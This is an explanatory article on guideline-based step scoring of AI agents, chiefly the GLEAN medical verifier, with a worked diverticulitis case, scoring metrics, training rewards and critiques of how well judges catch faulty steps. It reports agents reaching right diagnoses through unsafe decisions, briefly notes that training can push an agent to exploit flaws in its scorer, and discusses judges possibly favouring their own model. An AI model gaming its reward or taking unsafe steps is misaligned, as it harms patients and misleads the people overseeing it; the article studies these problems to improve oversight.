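# Scoring an AI agent's steps against expert guidelines

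## Agents, guidelines and the idea of a step score

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task by acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Professions that work this way have long written down how to make decisions, in documents such as clinical guidelines for hospital doctors and standard operating procedures for refund desks. Guideline-based step scoring compares each of an agent's actions with such a document and returns a number for how well they agree. Developers use these scores to check an agent's work before anyone relies on its answer, and sometimes to train the agent. Most of the research is medical. Medical guidelines are public and detailed, and a bad decision on the way to a diagnosis can hurt a patient even when the diagnosis is right.

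### One patient, three steps

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations, written reasoning, actions and final answer during a run. A step is one unit of that record, usually an observation with the reasoning and action that follow it. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) represents a run of $T$ steps as $\tau_{1:T} = \{o_t, a_t\}_{t=1}^{T}$, a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, followed by a final output $y$.

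In an invented case, a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with two days of pain in the lower left abdomen. She is otherwise healthy, her immune system is normal, her pulse and blood pressure are steady, and she can eat and drink. An agent handles the case as follows.

| Step | What the agent observes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abdominal pain for two days | Takes a history and examines the abdomen |
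| 2 | Tenderness at the lower left, no fever | Prescribes antibiotics, before any test |
| 3 | The same findings, with the prescription now on the chart | Orders a CT scan |

The scan shows inflamed pouches in the wall of the large bowel, with no abscess or perforation. The agent correctly concludes that she has acute uncomplicated diverticulitis.

Step 2 is still hard to defend. The agent prescribed antibiotics after only a history and an examination. Peery, Strate and colleagues, in *Diverticulitis Guideline Highlight*, a summary of the American College of Gastroenterology's 2026 guideline, warn that clinical evaluation alone is often inaccurate and advise a CT scan at first presentation. An older international guideline, *2020 update of the WSES guidelines* (Sartelli, Weber and colleagues, 2020), cites a study of 802 consecutive emergency patients with abdominal pain in which a clinical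 diagnosis of diverticulitis was right 65% of the time, against 95% with imaging. Even a correct diagnosis would not have justified the antibiotics. According to NEJM Clinician's *An overview of the 2026 ACG clinical guideline*, randomised trials show no better outcomes with antibiotics in uncomplicated disease when the patient is otherwise healthy and has no signs of systemic inflammation. If she had been frail or immunocompromised, antibiotics would have been appropriate once a scan had confirmed the disease.

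### What a check of the final answer misses

Outcome scoring rates a trajectory by its final answer alone, while process scoring rates the steps. The main accuracy figure in *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), a well-known medical test environment, is an outcome score. A doctor agent questions a simulated patient and orders tests over up to 20 exchanges, and a moderator program then compares its diagnosis with the true one. By that rule, the agent above and an agent that ordered the scan first both get full marks.

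A judge that sees only the agent's final reply cannot detect some faults at all. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. In one such fault, the agent refunds the right amount without the required eligibility check, and its reply to the customer is unchanged. A mid-sized language model that saw only the request and the reply could not detect the four types of fault that never reached the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in these types, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When the same model saw the whole trajectory and was told to check each step, it caught all 200 of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. The faults were artificial and the desk was simple, so the perfect score should not carry over to real agents. The reply-only judge's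 failure does apply to real agents, because it cannot distinguish a faulty run from a correct one when the requests and replies are identical.

An agent can reach a good answer through bad steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled the steps of tool-using agents on four sets of non-medical tasks, and between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real cardiology admissions to seven AI systems, releasing the evidence day by day, and clinicians rated a sample of the decisions. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with potential for moderate or severe harm, and 24.8% included one that was clinically unacceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system named in the audit, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its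 runs, but 35.2% of those runs contained a potentially unsafe decision. The most frequent failure was leaving out a time-critical action. The medical figures are higher than the non-medical ones, but they are shares of whole runs with at least one bad decision, not shares of steps, and they rise quickly as runs get longer.

The obvious remedy is to have experts mark every step, but this is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues' physician reference standard needed three ratings on each of 1,372 decisions, 4,116 in all, with senior physicians settling the widest disagreements. For *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists spent a total of more than 130 hours tracing the correct guideline route for 121 lung cancer patients. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, writing and reviewing 80 test cases took about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen, while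 a language model grader made 30,780 judgements for 28.70 dollars. These are different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in cost is large enough to be meaningful. Labels also apply only to the trajectories they were made for, so a new agent that behaves differently needs new ones.

Paying annotators does not guarantee that they will agree either. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues asked ten annotators with clinical backgrounds whether each of the same 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm. The annotators' agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

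### What a guideline contains

A guideline is a document in which experts state how a class of decisions should be made. Guidelines are attractive for step scoring because the experts have already worked out these decisions once for all patients of a given kind.

The Korean guideline on diverticulitis is typical. In *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for diagnosis and medical management*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) started with 12 clinical questions, reviewed the studies on each and made 20 recommendations, adopting a recommendation only if at least 70% of the expert votes supported it. Each recommendation has two ratings under GRADE, a widely used system. The level of evidence, from high to very low, is how confident the panel is that the true effect is close to the estimate. The strength of the recommendation, mainly strong or conditional, also depends on harms, costs, feasibility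 and what patients want.

The strength of a recommendation does not always match the quality of its evidence. The Korean panel rated the evidence for managing uncomplicated disease without antibiotics as high, yet made the recommendation conditional and left the choice to the clinician's judgement. It strongly recommended active and careful treatment for immunocompromised patients, although the evidence was low-grade. Panels also differ in how strongly they recommend the same step. The Korean panel strongly recommended CT for suspected diverticulitis, while Sartelli and colleagues graded it 2B (2 for a weak recommendation, B for moderate evidence). A scorer that treats every recommendation as a rule will therefore mark some defensible decisions as errors.

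A clause is a single recommendation in a guideline, stating what to do, for whom and when. Guideline Central (2026) reproduces the American clause relevant to step 2: "We suggest against routine antibiotics for low-risk patients with acute uncomplicated diverticulitis." The verb "suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, where "recommend" would mark a strong one. Another sentence exempts patients who have high-risk features, are immunocompromised or frail, or cannot be cared for safely at home. The clause applies only to uncomplicated disease, which a scan is needed to establish. At step 2 nobody could have known whether the clause applied to this patient, so the case against the prescription depends on both this clause and the advice to scan first.

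Many guidelines also contain flowcharts, in which each box is a decision and each branch leads to another decision or to a treatment. The American lung cancer guideline that Unell and colleagues used has this form, and their oncologists used each patient's notes to move from box to box.

Other fields have equivalents, such as checklists, protocols and standard operating procedures. Mohammadi's support desk, for example, has a short refund procedure that fixes the order of actions far more tightly than most medical guidelines do. The agent first checks who the customer is, then finds the order and consults the policy that covers the item. It must confirm that the customer is eligible before issuing a refund, and the refund must match the approved amount exactly. It passes ineligible cases to a human, and its reply may promise only what the records support.

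### The step alignment score

A step alignment score measures how well one step agrees with a guideline. "Alignment" here means agreement with a text, not the broader sense of an AI system sharing human values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer might give the three steps of the diverticulitis case 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9.

What those numbers are for is less obvious than it looks, because people use them to answer three different questions.

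The score is an estimate of whether a step complied with the guideline, and it can be tested by asking experts who have read the same clauses. The 0.2 at step 2 is a good result here because it shows a reviewer which step to look at.

Estimating whether the agent's final answer is right requires combining the scores over the whole trajectory and converting them into a probability, which is tested against the patient's true diagnosis. The 0.2 is the right score for the prescription, but it should have little effect on this probability, because the later scan settled the diagnosis regardless of what the agent had prescribed.

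A step score can serve as a reward that determines which behaviour training reinforces. The scorer is then judged by how the agent behaves after training. This is the most demanding use, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scorer.

The written reasoning in a trajectory complicates all of these uses, because language models do not always reach a decision in the way that reasoning suggests. *GroundEval* (2026) therefore bases its scores only on externally observable traces of what an agent did.

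### How researchers measure a scorer

Most published comparisons are about whether the final answer is right, and they use the same few measures. Suppose a scorer gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to two trajectories with correct answers, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two with wrong answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the example, the correct trajectory scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and lower in the other (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the trajectories, so halving every score would not change it.

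The Brier score does depend on the stated probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the same four trajectories, it is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. A scorer that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The evaluator sorts trajectories into bins by confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

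$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If ten trajectories have a confidence of 0.8 and six are correct, the gap is 0.2. If another ten have a confidence of 0.3 and three are correct, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.1. A low ECE alone does not show that a scorer can distinguish good runs from bad ones. If half of all answers are correct, a scorer that gives every trajectory 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Both the Brier score and the ECE also shift with the share of faulty runs in the test set, as Mohammadi points out, so figures from different test sets are not directly comparable.

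Best-of-N accuracy measures how well a scorer picks correct answers from several attempts. The agent attempts each case N times, the scorer selects the trajectory it rates highest, and the accuracy is the share of cases in which that trajectory's answer is correct. If four attempts at one case score 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, only the answer from the attempt that scored 0.8 counts. If the selected answer is correct in seven cases out of ten, Best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. A case in which all N attempts are wrong counts as wrong whichever scorer is used.

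### Training on group-normalised rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. The most relevant variant here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The agent attempts the same case several times, each attempt receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$, is called the advantage and measures how good an attempt was compared with the rest of the group. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. Suppose four attempts at the diverticulitis case receive 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0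 for a wrong one, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the antibiotics-first run is one of the two correct ones, training reinforces everything in it, including the early prescription. Deducting 0.5 from that run's reward for the bad step lowers its advantage to about +0.3 and raises the other correct run's to about +1.5. When all attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

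### Ways of producing the score

Researchers score steps in several ways. In GLEAN, the system of Zhang and colleagues, a judge model, which is a language model instructed to rate steps or answers, reads the relevant guideline at every step. Researchers can also compile the guideline into explicit pathways beforehand, as Unell and colleagues did with their flowchart, and measure how much a model's path overlaps with the prescribed one. In a third approach, experts or models distil the guideline into a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, and attach the criteria to steps. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rubric-based evaluator for agents in general. The main alternatives to these methods are process reward models, which learn to score steps from labelled examples, and outcome reward models, which learn to score whole trajectories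 by whether their final answers are correct.

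## A model reads the guideline at every step

The most direct way to score a step is to show a language model the guideline and the step and ask whether they match. GLEAN (short for "guideline-grounded evidence accumulation") does this for every step of a trajectory, then turns the ratings into a probability that the agent's final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues released it in March 2026 and presented it the same year at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

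### From the agent's answer to a rating for each step

GLEAN chooses guideline documents based on the answer at the end of the agent's trajectory. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracts the main diagnosis from that answer, and the system looks for documents whose titles contain the same words. If several titles match equally well, the system ranks them with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The judge rates every step against the top K documents. In the diverticulitis case, it gets a document about diverticulitis even when it rates step 1, where the agent knew only that the patient had abdominal pain.

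The documents come from a public collection of about 38,000 texts, originally gathered to train a medical language model. It includes guidelines from the World Health Organization and from NICE, the British body that sets clinical standards, but about 87% of the texts are articles from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced medical encyclopaedia. The average WikiDoc article is about 1,000 words long, compared with nearly 14,000 for a WHO document. The guideline GLEAN uses may therefore be an encyclopaedia entry with no expert panel or graded evidence behind it. The collection also dates from 2023, so it cannot contain the 2026 American advice on antibiotics.

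For each rating, the judge sees the earlier steps, the current observation, the agent's reasoning and action, and one guideline. It is prompted to act as a board-certified clinician and a strict evaluator of compliance. It must answer YES only if the information so far clearly supports the step and the step is consistent with the guideline, and NO if the step is unsupported, premature, at odds with key facts or with a recommendation, missing a required check, or not justified as the next thing to do. A reviewer can't tell from a low score which of these faults the judge found. The judge must also consider whether the step is clinically appropriate, so the rating reflects both the step's agreement with the guideline and the judge's own medical knowledge.

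GLEAN scores each step by the probability that the judge answers YES. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and GLEAN calculates the probability of YES from the ten most likely first tokens of the reply. If the judge gives YES 0.9 and NO 0.1, the step scores 0.9. This gives a finer scale than a verdict and needs only one token of output. The idea comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that it was correct. Larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. But those models were judging self-contained claims, so the results don't show that a small model's 0.4 for a prescription is as accurate.

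When K is more than one, the judge rates the step against each guideline separately, and GLEAN keeps the lowest rating and the average. If the judge rates the early prescription 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 against three guidelines, the step's two features are 0.2 and 0.5.

### Why the ratings become log-odds

Let $Z = 1$ if the agent's final answer is correct and $Z = 0$ if it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a correct answer after step $t$ as the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

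$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid\tau_{1:t})}{P(Z=0\mid\tau_{1:t})}=\frac{P(Z=1\mid\tau_{1:t-1})}{P(Z=0\mid\tau_{1:t-1})}\times\frac{P(o_t,a_t\mid\tau_{1:t-1},Z=1)}{P(o_t,a_t\mid\tau_{1:t-1},Z=0)}$$

Applying this from step 1 to step $T$ and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(Z=1\mid\tau_{1:T})}{P(Z=0\mid\tau_{1:T})}=\log\frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(o_t,a_t\mid\tau_{1:t-1},Z=1)}{P(o_t,a_t\mid\tau_{1:t-1},Z=0)}$$

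Everything so far is exact. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent, because each ratio takes the whole history into account. But nobody can compute the ratios, which measure how much more often the agent would take a given step at a given point in runs that end correctly than in runs that end wrongly.

GLEAN replaces each ratio with a surrogate, the log-odds of the step score, $\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$. This is positive when the score is above 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative below it. The substitution would be exact if the odds were even before the step and $s_t$ were the probability of a correct final answer after it. But the judge scores the step's compliance with the guideline, which can differ from that probability. At step 2 of the diverticulitis case, for example, the prescription breaks the guideline but has little bearing on the diagnosis. Only experiments can establish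 how good the surrogate is.

The sum also gets a discount factor $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5:

$$S_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{\,T-t}\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts half as much as the one after it. Zhang and colleagues add this weighting, which is not part of Bayes' rule, because early ratings are noisy. It also keeps a long run from having a large sum just because it is long, since the weights never add up to more than 2.

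A calibrator then converts the sum into a probability, $\hat p=\sigma(w^\top S_T+b)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. With several guidelines, $S_T$ has two components, one for the lowest ratings and one for the averages, and $w$ holds a weight for each. The weights correct for ratings that are too extreme or too moderate. The bias $b$ takes the place of the prior log-odds and also corrects for any general leniency in the judge. GLEAN fits the weights and bias to 100 trajectories with known outcomes by Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates a distribution of plausible values instead of one best set. It then draws 2,000 sets from that distribution and averages the resulting probabilities.

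### The diverticulitis case in numbers

Suppose the judge uses one guideline and is fairly lenient about the prescription.

| Step | Score | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. History and examination | 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.25 | 0.549 |
| 2. Antibiotics before any test | 0.4 | −0.405 | 0.5 | −0.203 |
| 3. CT scan | 0.8 | 1.386 | 1 | 1.386 |

The contributions add up to 1.73. With an illustrative calibrator (weight 1, bias −0.5), the log-odds are 1.23 and the confidence is 0.77. If the judge had given the prescription 0.9 instead of 0.4, the confidence would have been 0.93, so a bad treatment decision has lowered the confidence in a correct diagnosis. The order also matters, because the ratings 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the poor one last, would give a confidence of only 0.58.

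GLEAN next decides whether to look further by measuring its uncertainty as the entropy $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence. The entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.69 nats when the confidence is 0.5. GLEAN looks further when the entropy is above 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence between about 0.20 and 0.80. Here the confidence is 0.77 and the entropy is 0.53, just above the trigger.

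For a triggered case GLEAN does two things. It adds the next-best guideline for the same diagnosis and rates every step against that as well, which Zhang and colleagues call guideline expansion. It also runs differential checks, in which the judge rates the steps against guidelines for competing diagnoses. Taking a history and ordering a scan are sensible for almost any abdominal pain, so high ratings for them are weak support for diverticulitis in particular. GLEAN corrects each score using $s_t^-$, the highest rating that any competing guideline gives the step:

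$$\ell(s^{\text{rec}}_{t,g})=\ell(s_{t,g})-\alpha\,\ell(s_t^-),\qquad\text{where }\ell(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. If a guideline for another bowel disease scores 0.7 at every step, its log-odds are 0.85, and GLEAN subtracts a fifth of that, 0.17, from each step's log-odds. The weights total 1.75, so the sum drops from 1.73 to 1.44 and the confidence from 0.77 to 0.72. A competing guideline that fits badly raises the confidence, because its log-odds are negative. If it scored 0.2 at every step, the confidence would rise to 0.85. GLEAN makes this adjustment only once, so a case can end up more uncertain than it was before, as in the first example.

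### The test with simulated patients

The setting is a simulated clinic that Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, using the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. All of them had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The agent reads the history of the illness, then requests examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it is ready to give a diagnosis. Hager and colleagues blanked out mentions of the diagnosis and kept only the findings from each radiology report, since the radiologist's conclusion would often have revealed it. The models they tested, all from the Llama 2 generation and now long out of date, frequently skipped tests that the guidelines require. Even the most thorough model ordered pancreatic enzyme tests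 for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis.

Zhang and colleagues used three of the four diseases, leaving out appendicitis, which Hager and colleagues' models diagnosed best. Restrictions on the hospital data rule out commercial models, so the agents ran on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B. For each model, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,000 trajectories, half of which ended in a correct diagnosis. The same model acted as agent and judge. A trajectory counted as correct if the final diagnosis matched the patient's disease, regardless of the steps before it. The antibiotics-first run therefore counts as correct, and a scorer is penalized for giving it a low score.

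GLEAN ranked the trajectories well. The AUROC figures by disease were as follows.

| Agent and judge | Guidelines used | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three, plus checks on uncertain cases | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-30B | One | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B | Three | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
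| Qwen3-30B | Three, plus checks on uncertain cases | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With three guidelines, GLEAN outperformed all eight rival scorers on every disease. Using those scores to pick the best of 16 attempts also raised the larger agent's accuracy from 58.9% for a single attempt to 78.3%, and the smaller agent's from 52.2% to 76.6%. With one guideline, the larger agent's accuracy was 72.4% when GLEAN chose among eight attempts and 71.7% when it chose among 16. More attempts produce more correct answers, but also more chances for a wrong one to score too high, and with a weaker scorer these two effects seem to eventually cancel out.

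### Which parts do the work

Zhang and colleagues built the system up one component at a time, using the smaller model and one guideline.

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) on the final answer | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Judge also sees the trajectory | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Judge also sees the guideline | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Judge rates each step, ratings accumulate | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
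| Calibrator added | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Adding the guideline raises AUROC the most. Calibration barely changes the ranking, as expected from a rescaling, but it cuts the calibration error by more than 80%. The raw confidences would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities.

Another test changed only the guideline text. AUROC was 0.63 with an empty placeholder, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed content. The placeholder result is slightly worse than plain P(True), so rating steps, adding up the ratings and calibrating them don't help without a guideline. This is the best evidence that the guideline text matters. Testing a long, detailed guideline for an unrelated disease would make it stronger, by separating the effect of relevant advice from that of a longer and more medical-sounding prompt.

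It is less clear how much accumulating the ratings helps. Zhang and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9 with three guidelines, and AUROC changed by less than 0.02 for either model. At 0.1, the last step has about 90% of the weight, yet AUROC was 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to come from the last rating, which the judge makes with access to the whole history. The increase from 0.79 to 0.85 in the table may come more from asking about a single step than from adding up ratings of many steps.

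When there are three guidelines, the lowest rating is a better signal than the average. The lowest rating alone gave an AUROC of 0.911 for the smaller model and 0.939 for the larger, compared with 0.887 and 0.903 for the average alone. Using both improved on the lowest rating by less than 0.003. This makes sense if most guidelines contain nothing against a given step, because averaging then dilutes the low rating from the one that forbids it. The risk is that a single irrelevant or misread guideline can give a good step a low score.

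### Cost, and what carries over to another agent

Scoring a trajectory against one guideline took an average of 4.7 model calls and 22,100 tokens. Three guidelines took 14 calls and 78,000 tokens. Extra checks on uncertain cases brought the average to 20.3 calls and 132,700 tokens, for an AUROC of 0.935 across the three diseases. Zhang and colleagues compared this with self-consistency, which runs the agent 16 times on the same case and counts how often the answers agree. Self-consistency took 78.3 calls and 135,200 tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.837. GLEAN's tokens are also cheaper than the totals suggest, because nearly all of them are text the judge reads, which costs less than text it writes. GLEAN's calls averaged under 7,000 tokens each, including the patient's history, so the judge cannot have been reading anything close to a full hundred-page guideline.

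The ranking carries over from one agent to another better than the probabilities do. With a calibrator fitted to its own trajectories, the larger model ranked the smaller agent's runs at an AUROC of 0.920, slightly better than the smaller model's 0.914 on its own runs. But the larger model's calibration error on those runs was 0.117, about twice the 0.055 it had on its own. The smaller model showed no such increase when it scored the larger agent's runs, with a calibration error of only 0.031. A developer who changes the agent will therefore probably need new labels for the calibrator, though the step ratings may still be usable.

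These figures also bear on whether a model should judge its own work. *AgentLTL* (2026) used a judge that none of its agents ran on, to avoid a model favouring itself. GLEAN uses the same model as agent and judge. In the cross-tests, the larger model was the better judge of both agents, including itself, so any self-favouring was too weak to outweigh the difference in ability. This is weak evidence, because the two models come from the same family. Medical evidence from *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* is mildly reassuring. A physician checked a judge model's verdicts without knowing which diagnoses came from the AI system and which from humans. In 37 patients with a diagnosis of each kind, there was no sign that the judge favoured either, but the physician and the judge disagreed so rarely that a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

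A change in the agent's accuracy also matters, even if the ratings behave as before. If the calibration set is half correct, like the test set, the bias $b$ corresponds to even starting odds. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the starting log-odds should be 1.39 higher, and the 0.77 in the example should be 0.93. The Qwen agents in Zhang and colleagues' test were right 52% and 59% of the time, so the error there is small, but it would be larger with stronger agents.

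### The proof behind the simple calibrator

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using so few parameters. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that the answer is correct given the whole trajectory, and $p_S(S)$ the best prediction possible from the sum $S$ alone. They assume that the sum loses little information, with an expected squared gap between $p_S(S)$ and $p^*$ of at most $\epsilon_{\text{suff}}$, and that the log-odds of a correct answer lie within $\epsilon_{\text{lin}}$ of a rising straight line in $S$. For a calibrator fitted to $M$ labelled trajectories, the printed bound on its expected squared error has three terms and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The information lost in the sum contributes $2\epsilon_{\text{suff}}^2$, and departures from the straight line contribute $\epsilon_{\text{lin}}^2/8$. The limited number of labels contributes a term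 of order $\sqrt{(d\log M+\log(1/\delta))/M}$, where $d$ measures how flexible the family of calibrators is. Using fewer parameters lowers $d$, which makes this last term smaller.

The first term should be $2\epsilon_{\text{suff}}$, without the printed square, because $\epsilon_{\text{suff}}$ already bounds a squared quantity. For an $\epsilon_{\text{suff}}$ of 0.05, the correct term is 0.1 and the printed one is 0.005. The conclusion that simple calibrators need fewer labels still holds because it depends on the last term, but the penalty for reducing a trajectory to one number is larger than the printed formula implies.

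The bound is loose. With 100 labels and $d=2$, the square root is about 0.30 even without the $\delta$ term, up to an unspecified constant, while always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The proof also covers a calibrator that minimises squared error on the labelled set, whereas GLEAN averages over many plausible calibrators. The experimental evidence for a straight line is stronger than the theoretical argument. When Zhang and colleagues sorted trajectories into bins by $S$ and plotted the log-odds of being correct in each bin, a line explained 94% of the variation.

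### Nobody has checked the step scores

All of these results concern the final answer. The hospital records contain a diagnosis for each patient but no ratings of individual steps, so both the calibrator's training and the AUROC figures are based on whole trajectories. The AUROC can therefore be high even when individual step ratings are poor. In the diverticulitis case, the judge might rate the first two steps almost at random and still do well, because the last step has more than half the weight.

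Zhang and colleagues' study with clinicians comes closest to filling this gap. Three certified clinicians each reviewed 50 trajectories of three to eight steps, some correct and some incorrect. For each step, a web page showed them the observation, the agent's reasoning and action, and GLEAN's confidence and uncertainty. They marked the step where the agent first went wrong and the step where it made the key correct decision. They then rated how easy to use and how useful the metrics were.

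The clinicians rated it highly on five-point scales, with averages of 4.36 for interpretability, 4.12 for clinical utility and 4.67 for overall usefulness (equal to the average of two fives and a four). One said the metrics helped show where to look. They agreed substantially on diagnostic errors, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.78.

That kappa measures how far the clinicians agreed with each other, not whether GLEAN's scores fell at the steps they marked. Zhang and colleagues had the data to make that comparison but report no result for it. Even the agreement among clinicians may be inflated, because all three saw the same confidence figures while they searched for errors, and a sharp drop at one step would lead them all to look harder there. A group working without the scores would have shown how much this mattered and whether the scores helped anyone find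 errors faster or more accurately.

A direct check is feasible. For *ClawTrack* (2026), a system that scores agents turn by turn, a few annotators with at least three years' experience in the relevant field rated 50 turns on four dimensions, using the same rubrics as the judge model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs. Fifty turns is a small sample, and ClawTrack's rubrics describe every scoring level, which makes them easier to apply than a medical guideline. But a clinical version for GLEAN would not need many more turns or annotators.

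Judges do less well than GLEAN's AUROC figures might suggest when researchers know which steps are wrong. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest equivalent outside clinical medicine. Its judges read a company's guidelines and a conversation between a customer and a service agent, then identified which guideline applied to each turn and whether the agent had broken it. Yang and colleagues simulated agents that followed a secretly altered version of the guidelines, so they knew which turns broke the original guidelines. The 318 conversations covered airlines, insurers and healthcare companies, and averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. GPT-5, since superseded, caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of the conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, caught 15% to 27% of the violations.

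A judge could probably do better on GLEAN's task than these numbers suggest. Yang and colleagues searched for violations that a judge model would miss, and their judges had to pick the relevant guideline as well as apply it. A GLEAN judge answers one question about one step and one document. But GLEAN's judges are small models, and model size made a very large difference in CompliBench. Training also helped. After fine-tuning on Yang and colleagues' simulated violations, a model of 8 billion parameters beat the leading general models.

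A reviewing clinician most needs to know where a run first went wrong, but this is harder to identify than whether a given step is correct. Fan and colleagues' best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time. They suspect that an early mistake makes the later steps wrong as well, and that noticing an error is easier than tracing it to its source. GLEAN's discount gives the earliest steps the least weight in the running confidence, so a reviewer looking for the first error should use the undiscounted step scores.

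It may also be a mistake to show the judge the agent's reasoning, as GLEAN's prompt does. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted eight kinds of error in correct runs by agents that work with medical records, then had six open-weight models judge the resulting 416 faulty trajectories. The judges were much more reliable when they had access to the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve them overall, and it reduced their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18, possibly because a fluent rationale makes a wrong number look right. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, scored below the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss drug overdoses that could have been dangerous. Judge models combined with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record performed best, catching 97% of the planted errors.

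### The agent's answer chooses the guideline

An agent can score well with a wrong diagnosis if its steps are consistent with that diagnosis. Suppose a patient has pancreatitis, but the agent settles early on cholecystitis, which can cause similar pain in the upper abdomen. It examines the patient, orders blood tests and an ultrasound, sees gallstones and gives its diagnosis. GLEAN then retrieves a guideline for cholecystitis, and all of those steps agree with it. The agent's decisive mistake was not testing the pancreatic enzymes. That omission is not a step, so it has no rating of its own, and the cholecystitis guideline gives the judge little reason to lower the ratings of the steps around it.

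The prompt offers some protection, because the judge must also decide whether the patient's data support each step. If an enzyme result on the chart pointed to the pancreas, a careful judge would find the final diagnosis unsupported, whatever the gallbladder guideline recommended. GLEAN's scores were also lower for wrong trajectories than for right ones, so consistent errors cannot have dominated the test.

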